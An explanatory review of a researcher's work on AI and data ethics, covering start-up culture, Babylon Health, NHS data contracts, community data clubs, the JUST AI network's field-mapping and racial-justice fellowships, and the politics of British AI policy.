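The pressure also affected who could start a company. Some founders had gone two years without pay. The programme celebrated this as dedication, although only people with another source of money can afford it. Women discussed how to look like serious candidates for investment while visibly pregnant. Founders of companies making women's health products struggled to convince investors that a market existed.

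Powell and colleagues also criticise their own earlier work. The 2019 article described the few positions open to developers without explaining why there were so few. The researchers had also opened many conversations by saying they were interested in ethics, and they noticed participants retrospectively describing business decisions as ethical. This opening may therefore have prompted some of the idealism they recorded.

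They conclude that care and capability should apply to organisations and whole industries as well as to individuals. An organisation would need to be able to hear criticism, accept responsibility for harm, and change. They also argue that separating ethics from regulation weakens a society's ability to look after itself. This brings Powell closer to the defenders of principles than her 2020 post suggests, since both want enforceable ethical commitments. The article is less clear about how a start-up that needs money next month could behave differently. A comparison with firms funded by grants, customers or their own workers would help show how much of the trouble comes from venture capital and how much from running any small business.

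Babylon Health, which Powell wrote about in 2025, shows what can happen when a public service depends on such a company. Babylon offered NHS patients video appointments through an app called GP at Hand, and promoted software that assessed their symptoms. Its stated mission was to make health care accessible and affordable for everyone on earth. In 2018 it announced that its software had scored higher than the average doctor on exam questions for general practitioners. Fraser, Coiera and Wong replied in *The Lancet* that the company's study gave no convincing evidence that the software would outperform doctors in realistic conditions. Babylon still joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2021, valued at about four billion dollars, and went bankrupt in 2023. Another company bought the British business, so patients kept their service.

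Companies fail for many reasons, so bankruptcy does not prove that a company's staff behaved badly. A start-up seeking investment has good reason to publicise an impressive score, and a conscientious employee can do little about that. The NHS was in a much stronger position because, as the customer, it could have made further contracts depend on independent trials and on what patients and doctors reported.

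### Ethics beyond the single company

Powell considers public bodies and neighbourhoods in a chapter of Söderström and Datta's *Data Power in Action* (2024). She argues that powerful organisations have taken over the phrase "data ethics" to make their existing business look legitimate. One of her examples is the ethics board that Google announced in 2019 and abandoned after about a week. She instead defines data ethics as a range of practices, including organising around data and contesting how others use it.

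Her example at the national scale is Palantir, an American company that had managed data for intelligence and immigration agencies. It won a contract to handle NHS data early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government had suspended its normal purchasing rules. Foxglove, a campaigning organisation, argued that the health service should build up its own expertise instead of depending on technology firms. For Powell, the episode shows that people cannot leave ethics entirely to regulation, because a government may set the rules aside in a crisis. She also says that Palantir's systems would bring in biases from American health data, but offers no evidence of what data the company had used. Despite the campaign, NHS England chose a group led by Palantir in November 2023 to run its new national data platform.

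Powell worked with Ratio Research, a British organisation, on plans for "data clubs" in Walworth, a poor part of south London. Up to 15 clubs of 20 people would meet every two weeks. Members would save between £1 and £5 a week, lend one another money, and collect data about their health and their community. The model came partly from Glasgow, where women in savings groups had begun to share data from apps and wearable devices and to talk about the stress in their lives. A neighbourhood ethics committee would connect the clubs and help them decide how to manage and share the data. When the researchers ran a stall to ask Walworth residents what data they wanted, people asked about green spaces, local history and whether other mothers lived nearby.

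Powell does not assume that small projects are always better. She cites simulations of travel in London after lockdown, in which large datasets revealed more variety than the modellers had expected. She values the clubs because members would have reason to trust one another and could decide what their data meant. The clubs were still a plan when she wrote the chapter, so it contains no results. They would also have limited authority. A committee in Walworth could stop a club from selling its members' step counts but would have no say over their hospital records.

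## The JUST AI network: mapping a field and trying to change it

JUST AI (Joining Up Society and Technology in AI) gave Powell money, staff and a public platform to try out her ideas on the field of AI ethics. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), which distributes public research money in Britain, announced the network on 5 February 2020, according to Research Professional News' *New JUST AI network aims to establish a multidisciplinary research base*. Its partner was the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies how data and AI affect people and is funded by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust. LSE dates Powell's directorship from 2019 to 2023, so she apparently took the post before the public launch.

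In her founding post, Powell complained that research on AI ethics was scattered across academic disciplines, and promised to bring together "thinkers and doers". In *JUST AI*, Powell (2021) lists three aims for the network: to describe the people, ideas and institutions in the field, to help people from different disciplines and backgrounds work together, and to make room for difficult or emerging topics such as racial justice, the right to refuse AI, and AI's environmental harms. The team was small for these aims, with the Ada Lovelace Institute's *About JUST AI* listing a director, two full-time researchers, a graduate assistant and a visiting postdoctoral fellow.

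In 2022 the network moved from the institute to LSE. In a note on its website, the institute calls JUST AI a pilot project from which it learned about funding and hosting fellowships, but gives no reason for the move.

### Two separate literatures on justice

Before mapping AI ethics, the team had to decide which work to include, a problem it describes in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping AI and data ethics*. A narrow search would leave out important work, while a broad one would bring in too much irrelevant work. Many people who write about ethical problems also never use the word "ethics", and the team thought this might be especially true of people with the less dominant perspectives it wanted to include.

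The researchers began with a small survey of Britain's AI ethics community and a literature review, which suggested topics to search for. They then searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "AI ethics", "data ethics", "data justice" and "responsible AI". They used the results to draw two networks, one linking articles to their authors and the other linking articles to their journals. An author who had written about both data justice and responsible AI would connect those two groups of articles, but such links were scarce. The searches produced largely separate clusters, connected by only a handful of journals, such as *Science and Engineering Ethics*.

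The team later drew on thousands of papers, including some that had not been peer reviewed. It found a similar division in the work on justice. Papers on data justice formed one small group and justice-related papers within AI ethics formed another, and Powell reports that few authors connected the two. The team also read the papers and found that understandings and histories of justice differed even within the small data justice group.

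For example, one researcher might adjust a face recognition program until it makes equally few errors on dark and light skin, while another might work with residents who do not want the police to use the program at all. Both study justice, but they would probably publish in different places and with different colleagues.

The maps do not show whether two such researchers read each other. They connect papers through shared authors and journals, so two groups could cite each other constantly and still look separate. Searching for four fixed phrases may also exaggerate the gap, because an author usually picks one label for a paper. A database of academic publications also leaves out most activism, which is half of what data justice means. Citations would be a better test. Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* sets out a plan to map citations, using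 papers from philosophy, the humanities and a preprint archive.

The JUST AI team was open about much of this. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How we work*, it calls all maps "partial, biased and incomplete", and it expected the early patterns to change as it added keywords and databases. Birkbeck's *The JUST AI Project*, the abstract for a talk by Powell, presents the maps as one of several methods, useful for finding topics to investigate in other ways. Hickman, Powell and Bard (2023) go further in *The JUST AI network*, saying that their research "makes a network appear" instead of describing one that exists. That is a reasonable aim for people who want to change a field, but it makes the maps weaker evidence of what the field was like before the team arrived.

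The Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI reflection prototype*, one of the team's tools, let people place themselves on its map of the field. Users answered questions about their interests and background, and after a couple of minutes the software drew a branching diagram, which the team called a data and AI ethics "fingerprint". Users could then compare their position with other people's and look for collaborators. The team used the tool in workshops with researchers and activists, but the published descriptions do not report how many collaborations followed.

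Later research suggests why the two literatures might stay apart. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists. He found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on numbers or automation, but not when it relied on people's lived experience. Interviews cannot measure how far apart the two literatures are today, but they support Powell's view that the field does not treat all kinds of evidence equally. JUST AI itself benefited from the preference for numbers and automation. Its maps and early research identified racial justice as a gap in the field, and the AHRC then agreed to fund fellowships to address it.

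### Ninety-eight proposals for four awards

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its *Call for proposals* (2020) on 10 August. According to the call, JUST AI's initial research had shown that the most frequently cited papers in British AI ethics were by white scholars and relied mainly on European and North American philosophy. The call gives no figures to show how large the imbalance was.

It offered at least four grants of £10,000. Two were for research, one for a creative project, and one for a policy brief that would draw on the other fellows' work. Applicants could live anywhere and needed neither a degree nor a university post. They had 20 days to send a CV and a letter describing the project in up to 500 words. Staff checked eligibility, a commissioning board reviewed the proposals, and some of its members held interviews, where applicants could also discuss what support they would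 need.

The board assessed applicants for the research grants using criteria from a template for dismantling systemic racism at the Oxford Internet Institute. The criteria were an applicant's research on social justice, work with communities, service, teaching and mentoring, and how much their perspective and experience would add to the network. Race, ethnicity, gender and disability counted towards the last criterion. The institute later said it had wanted to reward emerging talent over previous funding or recognition. The teaching criterion fits that aim poorly, since people outside universities have fewer chances to teach.

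The network received 98 proposals and accepted about one in 25, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Announcing the four JUST AI AHRC-funded Fellowships to address racial justice* (2020). The four awards went to five people:

- Yasmine Boudiaf, a creative technologist, proposed an ethical framework for working with data. Groups that had resisted having data extracted from them would write it together online and keep revising it.
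- Sarah Chander, a specialist in racial justice and digital rights, took on the policy project and set out to identify the most pervasive racial justice issues in British data and AI policy.
- Irene Fubara-Manuel, a researcher and artist, studied the "streaming" tools that sort applications for British visas. She wanted to work with other people to imagine alternatives that would treat all migrants fairly.
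- Erinma Ochu, a neuroscientist and filmmaker, and Caroline Ward, an artist and designer, work together as Squirrel Nation. They planned to re-enact the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, by reading texts aloud with others and editing the recordings into a multimedia piece.

The fellowships required a lot of work for the pay. The call required each research fellow to write an article or report of 8,000 to 10,000 words and a blog post, contribute to the policy brief, and take part in lab meetings and a symposium. A fellow who worked full-time for the planned six months would have earned the equivalent of £20,000 a year. The fellowships were supposed to run from October 2020 to April 2021, but the first round did not finish until December 2021.

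The fellows presented their projects in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Prototyping AI ethics futures*, a week-long series of public events in 2021. Their panel discussed how to build and sustain a "network of solidarity". Chander and Squirrel Nation also wrote *Who gets to write the future?*, a post on the institute's *JUST AI blog* about policymaking from the perspective of anti-racist and creative practice.

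Chander later coordinated a coalition of 150 organisations that campaigned over the EU's AI Act, according to *Sarah Chander*, a profile by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). But she was already a senior adviser at European Digital Rights, which ran the campaign, when she presented her fellowship work, so we can learn little from her later influence about what the fellowship contributed.

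An evaluation could have helped answer that question. In *A co-produced evaluation of the JUST AI fellowship programme* (2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute invited bids from independent evaluators to examine how the board had chosen the fellows, how well the programme had supported them, and how it had affected their careers, the institute and research elsewhere. Bids were due on 29 November 2021, and work was to start in the week of 13 December, just as the fellowships ended. That was early to look for effects on the wider field. The institute does not appear to have published the result.

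### Disability, repair and science fiction

Three working groups took up other topics that the team thought the field had neglected. The group on rights, access and refusal started from critical disability studies, which examines how societies and technologies disable people. Its members asked what people could do about unwanted technology beyond claiming their human rights, because human rights arguments usually rely on the state for protection.

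Access and refusal can matter to the same person. A deaf student may need automatic captions to follow a seminar but object to the captioning company keeping recordings of everything she and her classmates say. One post on the network's blog considers a related tension between "scale and fit", because a product designed for millions of people may not suit a particular person's body.

The group commissioned research and art, and its work led to an ongoing research programme called Crip AI. "Crip" is an old insult that some disabled activists and scholars have reclaimed. Powell reports that the programme won an award for research shown during British Science Week and took part in the AI Anarchies autumn school.

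The sustainability group studied the materials and labour behind computing, including mining and the exploitation of workers. Its members included artists, environmental activists and people from the technology industry, and it planned a reading list and commissions. JUST AI also held a two-day meeting called Beyond Critique to Repair. Repair matters to the environmental argument because devices their owners can fix last longer, which saves the materials and energy needed to make new ones.

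The third group, on ethics in practice, took up the commercial pressures that Powell had seen among start-ups. It asked which incentives would encourage ethical behaviour early in a product's development and how developers could anticipate harm. The group had its own event in the 2021 series. Powell's later summary of the network describes work by the other two groups but does not mention this one, so it is unclear whether the group got further than asking these questions.

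In 2020 the network also commissioned science-fiction writers to base short stories on the work of early-career AI researchers. It presented them at public salons called Near Future AI, where audiences could discuss research that had not yet led to any product. Powell announced a book of the project the following year.

This is a respectable amount of activity for a team of five. However, most of the evidence comes from Powell and the institute. It covers what people made and discussed, but includes no accounts from engineers or officials who changed a decision as a result.

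### Out of step with policy

Powell and Fenwick McKelvey, a communication scholar at Concordia University, offer their own explanation for why the network had little immediate effect on policy. Their article, *AI policymaking as drama*, appears in McKelvey, Redden and colleagues' *(Un)Stable Diffusions* (2024), a journal issue on generative AI. They compare policymaking to theatre, in which governments and companies set the scene by deciding which problem is under discussion, and experts get a hearing only if their work fits that problem.

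Powell and McKelvey describe how the interests of British policymakers kept changing. In the mid-2010s, policymakers wanted statements of ethical principle. They then became interested in putting those principles into practice and in technical matters such as auditing, and by 2023 they had turned to risk and safety. JUST AI worked slowly, through art and long discussions about systemic injustice, and Powell felt that it did not always fit with the institute's other projects, which addressed current policy directly. Work on the environmental impact of AI was also harder because the government of the day was more interested in extending oil and gas exploration.

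Among the network's topics, environmental sustainability became a subject of AI policy within about a year of the project's end. Policymakers discuss race mostly as a matter of bias in software, and seldom consider how innovation may depend on exploitation. The right to refuse AI on the grounds raised by disabled people remains marginal.

The claim that policy changed after 2022 is well supported. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, independently found that Britain altered its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived threat to humanity. It is less clear that bad timing explains JUST AI's difficulty, since officials may struggle to use a story or an installation even when it is well timed. AI's rising electricity demand was reason enough for governments to take a later interest in sustainability, so that interest is not a sign of the network's influence.

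Powell and McKelvey also ask what academics can do in such a process. Academics who work as consultants may become dependent on the companies that pay for their research. Powell and McKelvey mention Luke Stark, who turned down $60,000 from Google in 2021 after it dismissed members of its AI ethics team. Academics who rely on independent evidence may find that nobody wants it. In 2016 McKelvey brought Canada's telecommunications regulator new measurements that suggested a mobile company was favouring some applications over others. The chair asked why the evidence was late, the company rejected it, and the hearing moved on to legal questions.

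Their third type is the "policy operator", a well-known scholar who can steer the agenda. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI experiments and then another urging Canada to pass its AI bill quickly. The minister cited the first letter to a parliamentary committee. He also referred to more than 300 meetings and consultations, most of which turned out to have been with industry and held after the government published the bill. Even this influence did not get the bill passed, and it lapsed in January 2025.

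Powell and McKelvey are more drawn to the "institutional killjoy", a phrase they take from the policy scholar Tess Lea for someone who stays involved, insists that officials keep their promises, and speaks up for the people with the least power. Powell and McKelvey also consider refusing to take part. They only partly acknowledge the drawbacks of these two positions. A scholar who keeps objecting may stop receiving invitations, and one who leaves gives up any chance to amend a bad proposal.

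The article contains Powell's most direct remarks on catastrophic risk from AI. She and McKelvey attribute the new attention to existential risk, a threat to the whole human race, to "long-termist" thinkers around the philosopher Nick Bostrom in Oxford, with money from the technology industry. They criticise the British government's November 2023 AI Safety Summit because it was invitation-only, with many guests from industry and very few civil society groups. They doubt that its declaration had much effect on British regulation. They also reject the field's assumption that policy with the right focus can make AI "safe".

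These criticisms mainly concern who set the agenda. Powell and McKelvey do not assess how likely a catastrophe is, and a danger can be real even if the people who publicise it have wealthy backers. The summit also had a practical result, since Britain used it to launch an institute that tests advanced models. Powell and McKelvey's stronger point is that a meeting about risks to everyone left out most of the groups that represent the public. The summit could have included more of them and still taken the most serious risks seriously.

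In *Four ways to feminist research praxis*, a 2025 briefing for the *Canadian Journal of Communication*, Powell draws more practical lessons from JUST AI. She uses "praxis" to mean research that also tries to change the situation it studies. She recommends that researchers reflect more on their own position and that networks direct resources to people with fewer connections. The fellowships directed resources in this way, with up to £40,000 for people the field had tended to overlook. She also wants institutions to sustain radical groups that work towards "accessible futures", even when those groups bring no short-term benefit.

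That last recommendation is hard to test. Some ideas need years to find an audience, and a funder that demands quick results will miss them. But people running a project that achieves nothing can also claim it is ahead of its time. A funder could ask such a group to say in advance what it hopes will have changed in five years, and then pay someone independent to check.
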